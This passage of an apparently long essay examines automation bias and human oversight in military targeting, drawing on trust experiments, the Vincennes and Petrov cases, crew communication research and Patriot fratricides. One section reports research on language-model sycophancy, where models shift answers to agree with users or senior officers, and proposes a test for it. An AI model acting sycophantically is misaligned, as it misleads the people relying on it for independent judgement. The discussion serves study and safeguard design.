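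Ten rounds in about 12 minutes are also too few for anyone to get used to a reliable system. A longer trial is practical, since in *Robots in the moral loop* 62 military cadets worked with a human or robot adviser over three months on tasks that included checking targets.

### Serving officers and soldiers

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, his summary of the research for the Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a war against a powerful adversary, and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, such as accuracy, human control and civilian deaths, to see which changed the ratings.

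On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Systems that shared control with a person scored 0.68, and fully autonomous ones 0.59. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. Trust fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no measurable difference.

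These ratings measure what officers say they would trust. An officer who asks for 95% precision in a survey may still accept a doubtful label at three in the morning. The descriptions also included facts, such as how many civilians the system would kill, that officers in a wartime headquarters wouldn't know when deciding whether to trust the software.

A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to use less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. This is less reassuring than the West Point result, but the two are compatible if cadets are more careful than civilians their age and less careful than senior officers.

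A newer study, *Black Box Warfare (2026)*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes much closer to real targeting. Its two experiments tested a replica of a military targeting decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

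One of the researchers behind what appears to be the same study describes it in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The researcher objects that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. The criticism is fair because much of the debate relies on studies of pilots, doctors and students.

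However, preferring a human source is a mistake only if the machine is at least as good. The participants' caution was sensible if the intelligence officers were more likely to be right, or if the participants had reason to think so. The result is also consistent with the accounts of hurried approvals in Gaza, because soldiers may be wary of a machine's recommendation and still act on it when their commanders have lowered the standard of confirmation.

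In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by contrast, people trusted a machine too much. Participants in two simulations identified threats and then received random feedback from a robot, which lowered their accuracy by about 20%. But they were less willing to change their minds about people they had identified as civilian allies than about those they had identified as enemies, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to harm someone than to hold back.

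This fits the Israeli result better than the headline findings suggest, since people in both experiments seem to have been less willing to follow the machine when doing so might harm civilians. That reluctance would protect civilians in real targeting only if the reviewer had a chance to recognise them. In the simulations, people made their own identification before the robot gave its assessment, but a targeting screen may show the label "launcher" from the start, and the reviewer may never recognise the vehicle as a farmer's lorry.

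### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to hide the machine's label until the reviewer has written down an answer. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* describes the underlying worry that people end up following the machine's decision cycle when the machine should be supporting theirs.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't take longer over the task.

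Judging a case before seeing the machine's assessment makes people more independent of it, but not necessarily more accurate. That independence is still valuable in targeting because it makes a second check worth having. When the analyst and the software disagree, somebody needs to look for a third source. If the rule is always to follow the analyst, the force will also discard the software's correct warnings.

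The aircraft experiments can't show how well this remedy works on a military task, because every participant answered before receiving advice. They may understate automation bias in systems that show the label and the picture together.

### Making people check

Designers can also slow people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs on 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's recommendation and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which may explain why few products include them.

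The designs made people think but did not require them to consult another source. A stricter version for targeting would keep the approval button locked until the officer had opened the original picture and seen its date. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how such a rule affects decisions to strike. Officers could easily come to open the picture without looking at it, so the rule would work better if they also had to record something that only the picture shows, such as the number of vehicles in the yard.

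*Black Box Warfare* reports that "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion in a military test. This is an improvement only if the extra recommendations people approved were correct, and the experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

### Training with failures

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists training, design and organisational processes among the main remedies. But if the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could make beginners more likely to follow its advice without teaching them when to doubt it.

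There is better evidence for showing trainees how the system fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. But the training didn't fully prevent people from following wrong advice.

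*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills (2024)* proposes continuing such exercises at work with planted errors, much like the test for busy reviewers described earlier. In the paper's hypothetical military example, operators combine satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance to detect hostile activity. If they miss too many planted errors, their leaders might make them use a checklist or decide that the time saved isn't worth the risk. The example includes no measurements of the drills' effect.

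A drill containing only machine errors could also teach people to distrust a good system, as happened to the students looking for camouflaged soldiers. Trainers could avoid this by including cases where the software gives a surprising but correct answer. They would then need to score trainees on both kinds of case, because otherwise someone who rejected every answer would get full marks.

### Showing how often the system is wrong

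In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands asked 24 people to identify targets in a simulation with an aid whose reliability varied. Half were told how reliable the aid was, and they matched their reliance to its actual reliability better than those who had to work it out for themselves. The study used a military task but did not take place in a real headquarters.

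Knowing how confident an automated aid is at the moment is more useful than knowing its average reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a flight simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates on the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

Targeting software could display the results of the random checks described earlier, for example "about one flag in six was correct here last week". If staff instead counted every approved target as correct, careless approvals would make the software look more accurate than it is.

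### What superiors reward

Better displays and training may not help much if an organisation rewards people for agreeing with the machine. Horowitz and Kahn note that an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. A War on the Rocks article likewise argues that doctrine, command climate and how superiors evaluate their staff determine whether people see using their own judgement as part of their duty or as a delay.

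In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A commander could apply this finding by reviewing a sample of approvals and refusals each week and asking what evidence supported them. Asking only why decisions took so long will teach staff to approve targets faster.

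## When a senior officer demands a fast answer

A general on a video link asks an analyst for a yes or no on whether the vehicle near the village is a launcher. The analyst thinks it probably is, but the picture is poor and the drone lost sight of the vehicle for two minutes. An accurate answer would include those doubts, which a yes or no leaves out.

Usually the question and the answer also pass through other people. The analyst tells the shift leader that it is probably a launcher but that the tracking has a gap. The shift leader tells the colonel that the analysts think it's a launcher. The colonel tells the general that it is a launcher. Nobody has lied, but each of them shortened the message for someone busier, and the general is now more certain than the analyst, who is the only one who studied the picture.

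Suppose a caveat has to pass through three people to reach the general, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. The general will hear it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the three people act independently. If they all know that the general hates hedging, all three will drop caveats more often. For the general to hear the caveat 90% of the time, each person would have to pass it on about 96.5% of the time.

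A general who hears no caveat therefore can't conclude that the original report had none. If 50 of 100 reports start with a caveat, about 17 still have it when they reach the general. The other 83 sound certain, but about 33 of them, or 40%, started with a caveat.

Software can make the imbalance worse. A database copies a label such as "launcher, 92%" unchanged to every screen, but an analyst's doubt is often lost or changed along the way because people have to remember and repeat it.

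Caveats can disappear from written documents too. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version for the public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 2004 that the agencies had misrepresented their own judgements by removing caveats from the public version. That version was not written for a commander, but the agencies had far more time to prepare it than the colonel has.

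### Why the expert stays silent

An expert who asks for more time gets the blame for the delay immediately, and by name. If the expert keeps quiet and the strike goes wrong, an inquiry may start months later and spread the blame among everyone who handled the file. On a purely selfish calculation, the expert stays silent when

blame for delay > chance of error × chance that an inquiry traces it to the expert × penalty

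The armed force has different costs. It gains from an objection when

cost of delay < chance of error × chance that another look catches it × harm from the error

Here is an example with invented numbers. The label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Annoying the general costs the expert 1 unit. An inquiry would trace an error to the expert one time in five, and the penalty would be 20 units, so silence costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 units. The expert says nothing. For the force, a ten-minute delay costs 2 units, a wrong strike does 100 units of harm, and another look catches 80% of errors. That look is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units, four times what it costs. (The expert's units and the force's measure different things, so only comparisons within each inequality mean anything.)

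If better records let an inquiry trace the error three times in five, the penalty for silence would be 1.2 units and the expert would speak up. The general could get the same result by reacting more calmly to delays, so that the penalty for objecting was only 0.3 units.

Heavier punishment is a cruder tool, because if it is too harsh, experts will object to sound targets. Suppose the penalty rises tenfold to 200 units, and the chance of error is only 1%. Another look would gain the force 0.8 units, less than it would lose from the delay. But staying silent adds 0.01 × 0.6 × 200 = 1.2 units to the expert's expected penalty, so the expert objects anyway.

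The inequality leaves out conscience, which makes some people speak up even when it harms them. It also leaves out a tendency that discourages speaking up. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An analyst who stops a strike on a real launcher has taken a visible action, and so is easier to blame than one who only kept quiet.

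### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

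The misidentification began with a transponder reading. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, and the Airbus was sending a civilian one. An operator on the Vincennes picked up both that code and a military one that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the Airbus as it left the airport, but the area from which his device collected replies stayed near the runway while the plane flew on. The military reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground.

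According to the investigation's timeline, the operator reported a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, another crew member had labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large display, and the ship had told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. Both the label and the message omitted "possible". A reviewing general gives the operator's words as "breaks as F-14", which would mean the original report was less tentative. The task force commander had no usable live data link to check this, and he told the ship to warn the aircraft before firing.

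One man did object when he saw the aircraft slowly climbing. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and his air-defence adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. On another American ship, USS Sides, crew members thought the aircraft was a regular passenger flight. They said they had told the officer in charge, who didn't remember being told. The captain of the Sides also decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned to a different plane. The published timeline, from which censors removed some text, shows no message telling Rogers of either judgement.

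The ship's radar showed the Airbus climbing steadily, to almost 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired its missiles. But in the last half minute before the decision, a petty officer wrongly reported that it was descending. Rogers's adviser passed this on without looking at the readout on the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but the investigators couldn't establish whether they had reached that belief independently. The large display that Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude in real time.

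Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously fit new data to that belief. This plausibly explains the petty officer's error, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected him, which had more to do with how Rogers had arranged his team. Rogers had seated his most trusted air-defence officer beside himself and given that officer radio duties as well, and a much less experienced officer had taken over the coordinating post. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this had removed a double check. The petty officer considered the new coordinator weak and began to broadcast updates whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

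The pressure on the Vincennes came from the lack of time and a confident subordinate, not from an impatient superior. Rogers resisted it for a while. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited until it was about ten miles away because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed that it was a fighter.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Fogarty's cautious conclusion seems the most reasonable, because accurate data would have removed the military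 code and the descent from Rogers's reasons for firing, but the aircraft would still have been heading towards him without responding to his warnings.

The US Department of Defense's report doesn't support the account, often given by Kahn and colleagues among others, that people overruled a machine that had identified the airliner correctly. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis, the ship's combat system, as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code, but the crew mostly failed to look at them and trusted another device on the ship that had picked up the wrong aircraft.

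Fogarty had recommended no disciplinary action against anyone, but Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he told his captain. Crowe recommended cancelling the letter, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. This leniency may have been fair to people who had seconds to decide, but in the inequality, the official penalty for passing on an unchecked report was close to zero.

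### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite warnings. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that his instructions were to base his decision on the computer readouts.

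Petrov doubted the warning partly because it was so clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, but under the protocol they were only a support service. The small number of missiles also made him doubtful. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told The Washington Post in 1999, in an interview retold in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected off cloud tops.

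Petrov had strong personal reasons to pass the warning on. The leadership needed to know without delay, and another officer was shouting at him to stay calm and do his job. If he had reported an attack, he told the BBC, "nobody would have said a word against it". Being right didn't protect him. His superiors praised him at first, but he was then interrogated repeatedly and reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he believed investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

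Petrov also dropped a caveat, though this is less often noticed. He told the duty officer at headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, but thirty years later he put the odds that night at 50-50. His case is a problem for the view that officers should report every doubt to their superiors, because a frightened leadership that heard "there is an even chance of a nuclear attack" might have behaved worse than one that heard "malfunction". But leaving out his doubt helped only because he was right. People on the Vincennes dropped the word "possible" in the same way.

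The Petrov story has probably become exaggerated over time. Several headquarters stood between Petrov and any launch, and one of them might well have recognised the false alarm. Soviet leaders would probably also have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching missiles. Most details of what happened in the bunker come from Petrov himself, who gave them many years later.

The crew of the Vincennes should have given more weight to a machine, whereas Petrov was right to give less. An order to trust the computer might have saved Flight 655, but it would have required Petrov to send a false report of a nuclear attack up the Soviet chain of command. An order to trust one's instincts would have suited Petrov but would not have helped the airliner, because the petty officer instinctively believed it was diving.

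Petrov did better because he compared the warning with what a real American attack would look like, a check that didn't depend on the system that produced the warning. Rogers's adviser could have made an even better check in about a second. A commander in a hurry would do well to ask "what have you checked it against?" instead of "is it a launcher?", since it is nearly as quick to answer.

### How rank muffles a warning

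Aviation has some of the best evidence on how rank affects communication, because recorders preserve what junior crew members said before a crash. At Tenerife in 1977, as a KLM jumbo jet began its take-off run in fog, the flight engineer asked whether a Pan Am plane was clear of the runway. The captain said that it was and carried on. The collision killed 583 people. The following year, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was busy with a landing-gear fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he had not reacted properly to his crew's remarks about fuel, and that they had not successfully communicated their concern.

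Psychologists call the difference in status between a captain and the rest of the crew the authority gradient. A steep gradient changes how people speak, even when it doesn't silence them. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, asked pilots what they would say to a colleague who was about to make a mistake. Captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint. The flight engineer's question at Tenerife was a hint, and so was "possible COMAIR", which raised a possibility without asking Rogers to act on it.

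Airlines responded with training now called crew resource management, which teaches captains to invite doubts and junior crew to state them plainly. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke, Bowers and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the review couldn't establish whether it made flying safer, because fatal accidents are too rare and too many other things about aviation have improved.

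The US Navy also acted on the Vincennes investigation's recommendation to study stress. Its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, ran through the 1990s and focused on teams in rooms like the one on the Vincennes. In one experiment from this work, reported in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to recognise rising stress and change how they communicated. The trained teams outperformed a control group in simulated operations. The result is encouraging, although a simulator can't reproduce the fear of being hit.

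In *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), Driskell and Salas found that people under stress, including leaders, became more receptive to one another's input. That fits the Vincennes better than the explanation that its captain was arrogant, because Rogers listened to his team and part of what they told him was false. Training leaders to listen will help only if the people who speak have checked their facts.

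Peacetime staffs also have this problem. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes US Army officers who routinely certified that they had met requirements when they hadn't, often because headquarters demanded more than anyone could do in the time available. The study covered matters such as training records, not strikes. But an officer who has learned to record unfinished training as complete may also record a target's identification as verified when it hasn't been.

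It is less clear how a superior's rank and AI advice together affect an officer's judgement, because the West Point experiment involved no superior. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officers to three conditions: no superior, a superior who asks for a quick answer, and a superior who has already said "that looks like a launcher to me". The AI's advice would be wrong in some rounds. The researchers would count how often each group endorsed a wrong label, and how often a caveat in an officer's private notes also appeared in the report to the superior. Detecting a rise in wrong endorsements from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent judgements in each group, which a staff college could manage.

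### Software that agrees with the boss

A commander who doesn't like the analyst's answer could put the question to a language model. The model has no career to protect, but its answer may still lean toward the commander's view. Developers usually train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Researchers call the result sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy dropped by as much as 27%. When a user responded to a correct answer by asking whether the assistant was sure, it often apologised and changed the answer. The researchers also found that, in the human ratings developers use for training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of a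 high score.

Developers have worked on the problem since then, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to how often a current model gives way. But the problem hasn't been easy to eliminate, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. A military version with different training might do better or worse, and an armed force should measure how often it gives way before relying on it.

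A sycophantic answer is dangerous in a headquarters because it looks like a second opinion. If a general types, "Confirm that the vehicle at the clinic is a launcher," a model that leans towards agreement will return the general's own view as an assessment, perhaps with three reasons. An analyst who disagrees then has to contradict both the general and the software. A staff officer who uses a model to summarise the analysts' notes also adds another stage at which a caveat can be lost. If a caveat has a 70% chance of surviving each stage, adding a fourth stage reduces its chance of surviving them all to 24%.

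Sycophancy is easy to test for. Testers can take 200 past cases with known answers and ask the system about each one three times, once neutrally, once with a hint that a senior officer thinks the object is a launcher, and once with a hint that he thinks it isn't. Only the hint changes, so any difference between the answers is sycophancy. In daily use, staff can ask for the evidence on both sides before anyone enters an opinion. They should also keep the question with the answer, so later readers can see whether someone asked for agreement.

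### A right to object

Most forces already let a subordinate question an order, but this achieves little if the officer who gave the order also writes the subordinate's next evaluation. Petrov's reprimand shows how hard this is to fix, because even when a rule protects objections, a superior can still fault the objector for something else, such as the logbook. To protect people who object, somebody outside the unit would also have to check later what happened to them.

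A narrower rule may work better in the moment. Some aircrews use a "two-challenge rule", under which a crew member who gets no proper reply to a warning repeats it, and may take over the controls if the second warning also gets no proper reply. An analyst can't take over a general's command, but the headquarters could require anyone who hears a specific doubt about a target to answer it in words before the strike goes ahead. Under this rule, a raised hand would not have counted as an answer to "possible COMAIR" on the Vincennes. Somebody would have had to say why the aircraft wasn't an airliner, and might have checked its altitude while doing so.

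This takes seconds when the doubt is easy to answer. It could take much longer if a nervous staff raised doubts about everything, so each doubt should have to be specific. "The drone lost the vehicle for two minutes" would qualify, but "I'm not comfortable with this" would not, even though an experienced analyst sometimes says this after noticing something they can't yet put into words.

### Putting a number on doubt

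Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to ensure that readers understand their words as the writers meant them. In a 1951 estimate, American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The current American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. The directive also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty. If a headquarters made the range a compulsory field in every target report, a missing range would be much easier to notice than a missing "probably". Each level might then pass the range on 97% of the time rather than 70%, and it would reach the general about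 91% of the time. The 97% and 70% figures are guesses.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to back risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is roughly the opposite of the objection that numbers give a false air of precision and embolden decision-makers. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest estimators. So a force that introduces numbers should also score its analysts' estimates against what turned out to be true, and tell them the results.

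A general who is given a confidence score also needs to know the reason for it. "Launcher, 75%" might come from a clear picture of an unfamiliar vehicle or a poor picture of a familiar one. The general should ask another specialist in the first case and send another drone in the second.

### A reviewer who works for somebody else

An independent reviewer avoids the expert's dilemma because the impatient general doesn't control the reviewer's career. The reviewer needs the original data and the authority to delay a strike, since otherwise the review only adds another signature. These reviewers could handle the targets already set aside for long review.

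On the Vincennes, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which left no time for an outside reviewer. Crowe made more practical suggestions. He proposed that the air-defence officers confirm any report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire, and that the large display show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. Designers have to build the check into the screen when decisions take seconds.

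A reviewer can also help when nobody involved has doubts. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A right to object would not have prevented the error, because everyone agreed. They had been fighting for 20 hours and expected the enemy, which may be why they all reached the same conclusion.

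Ramos opposes letting machines decide to kill, but he thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That would be a good use of AI in a hurried headquarters. The software could check whether the proposed attack is consistent with the position of friendly troops, the last confirmed sighting and the reported altitude, no matter how senior the person proposing it is. It would have to use data that the people in the room weren't already relying on.

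### When the clock runs out

When the answer doesn't come in time, what happens next depends on a default that somebody chose beforehand or that nobody consciously chose. On the Vincennes, the default was to treat the aircraft as hostile. The crew first labeled it "unidentified assumed enemy", and Crowe believed they would have acted much the same without the F-14 report. Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, Crowe told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The airliner had to show that it was not a threat, but its pilot was probably not listening to the frequency on which the ship was calling him.

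Past experience may have made that default seem safer than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were commercial. A crew could easily have concluded that an aircraft worth challenging was almost certainly military. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, and the ships had rarely needed to challenge them. A crew could therefore learn little from these figures about what to assume when an airliner did something unusual.

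A simple calculation shows why commanders should settle the default in advance. Suppose a captain counts all lives equally and must choose between firing on an aircraft that may carry 290 passengers and risking an attack. If the attack would kill 37 people, as the Iraqi attack on USS Stark did in 1987, the captain should fire only if at least 89% sure that the aircraft is attacking (290 ÷ 327). If the attack would kill a crew of 400, the threshold falls to 42% (290 ÷ 690). Navies don't count lives this way, and the calculation leaves out the chance of stopping a missile later. But changing the attack's assumed death toll more than halves the threshold, and a captain can't work through that in under a minute with gunfire outside.

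A default is also fairer if the people it endangers know about it. Fogarty wanted Washington to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet, with a separate procedure for small aircraft and helicopters. Flight 655 had clearance to climb only to 14,000 feet, which is below that threshold. Crist rejected the proposal because the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter.

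For most attacks on land, the default should be to hold fire. The launcher beside the clinic may escape, but the force can usually look for it again, whereas it can't undo a strike on what turns out to be a lorry. Without an explicit rule, a busy headquarters may drift towards firing. Wood and colleagues mention concerns that decision-support systems could strengthen "action bias", the tendency to act when waiting would be better. A screen showing a target, a recommended weapon and a countdown encourages that tendency. There should be an exception for a launcher that is about to fire, since waiting could then also lead to deaths.

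A hold-fire default also helps the analyst, because the delay comes from a rule that unconfirmed targets must wait rather than from one person's refusal to say yes. The general may still have the authority to order the strike, but must do so under his or her own name, with the analyst's doubt on the record.

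## Stopping a weapon, and limiting one that cannot be stopped

A rule to hold fire works only while a weapon is waiting for somebody's approval. Once a missile is in the air, or an air-defence system is in automatic mode, the attack goes ahead unless a person overrides it. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to stop the weapon and get the command through. An override therefore works only if

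time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before impact

Suppose that 20 seconds before impact, a drone shows its operator which vehicle it is about to hit. The operator takes 5 seconds to look at the right screen, 8 to see that the supposed launcher is a lorry and 3 to decide. The command takes 2 seconds to reach the drone and turn it away. The total is 18 seconds, so the drone turns away in time. If the operator is watching four drones and takes 9 seconds to look at the right screen, the total is 22 seconds and the override comes too late.

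Even if the average override takes less time than the warning allows, many overrides may come too late. If a drone gives 20 seconds' warning and overrides take 18 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about three in ten will be too slow, assuming the times follow a bell curve. To cut that to one in a hundred, the drone would have to give about 27 seconds' warning.

Deciding to stop a weapon can take far longer than pressing the button that stops it. In December 2024, an American warship in the Red Sea shot down a US Navy Super Hornet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word spread that this might be friendly fire. Navy investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A missile can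 reach a nearby aircraft in much less time.

### A supervisor with nothing to do

People who rarely need to intervene become worse at it. Hawley describes this in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, mostly as an engineering psychologist. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked for help with a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

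A bored supervisor loses track of the situation. Someone who identifies every aircraft by hand knows which ones took off an hour ago and which are due back, but someone watching software do it may know only what is on the screen when the alarm sounds, and has to work out the rest during the minute of panic. This increases both the time to notice and the time to understand in the override inequality.

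Skill fades more slowly, over months or years. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Simulators can help, but Hawley doubts they solve the problem, because trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which an override matters most.

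He objects to leaving a person in charge of an automatic system without the training or information to correct it. He considers automation necessary against a large volley of ballistic missiles, and he warns that operators can also interfere too much.

### Two allied aircraft in eleven days

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the task of stopping ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board.

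The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft should have answered automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the airmen no warning. The Patriot crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

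The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and the lack of a transponder signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq actually had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had that picture.

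The British inquiry reported that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The shorter figure may cover only the last stage of the engagement, though neither document explains the difference. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so its figure is probably better for the whole episode.

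Waiting even a few more seconds might have saved the Tornado, because the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited for a real anti-radiation missile to change course might have died. US Central Command found no negligence and called the launch "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials blamed the transponder. The British list of causes is longer and more useful, because transponders sometimes fail.

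On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain either finding. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the summary, according to a Washington Post article kept by the AI Incident Database.

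In Hawley's fuller account, no operator classified the F/A-18 itself as a missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the system in automatic mode, standby was the only thing preventing a launch, and the first available launcher fired. While searching for the false target, the missile's seeker found the F/A-18.

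This account comes from Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army afterwards and whose team read the inquiry documents, but it isn't an official finding. If he is right, the officer removed the safeguard without realising it, and then had only the missile's flight time to understand what had happened and abort the missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he didn't. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and it seems harsh to expect a quick override from someone who may not have known that he had ordered a launch.

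### Rare errors and many aircraft

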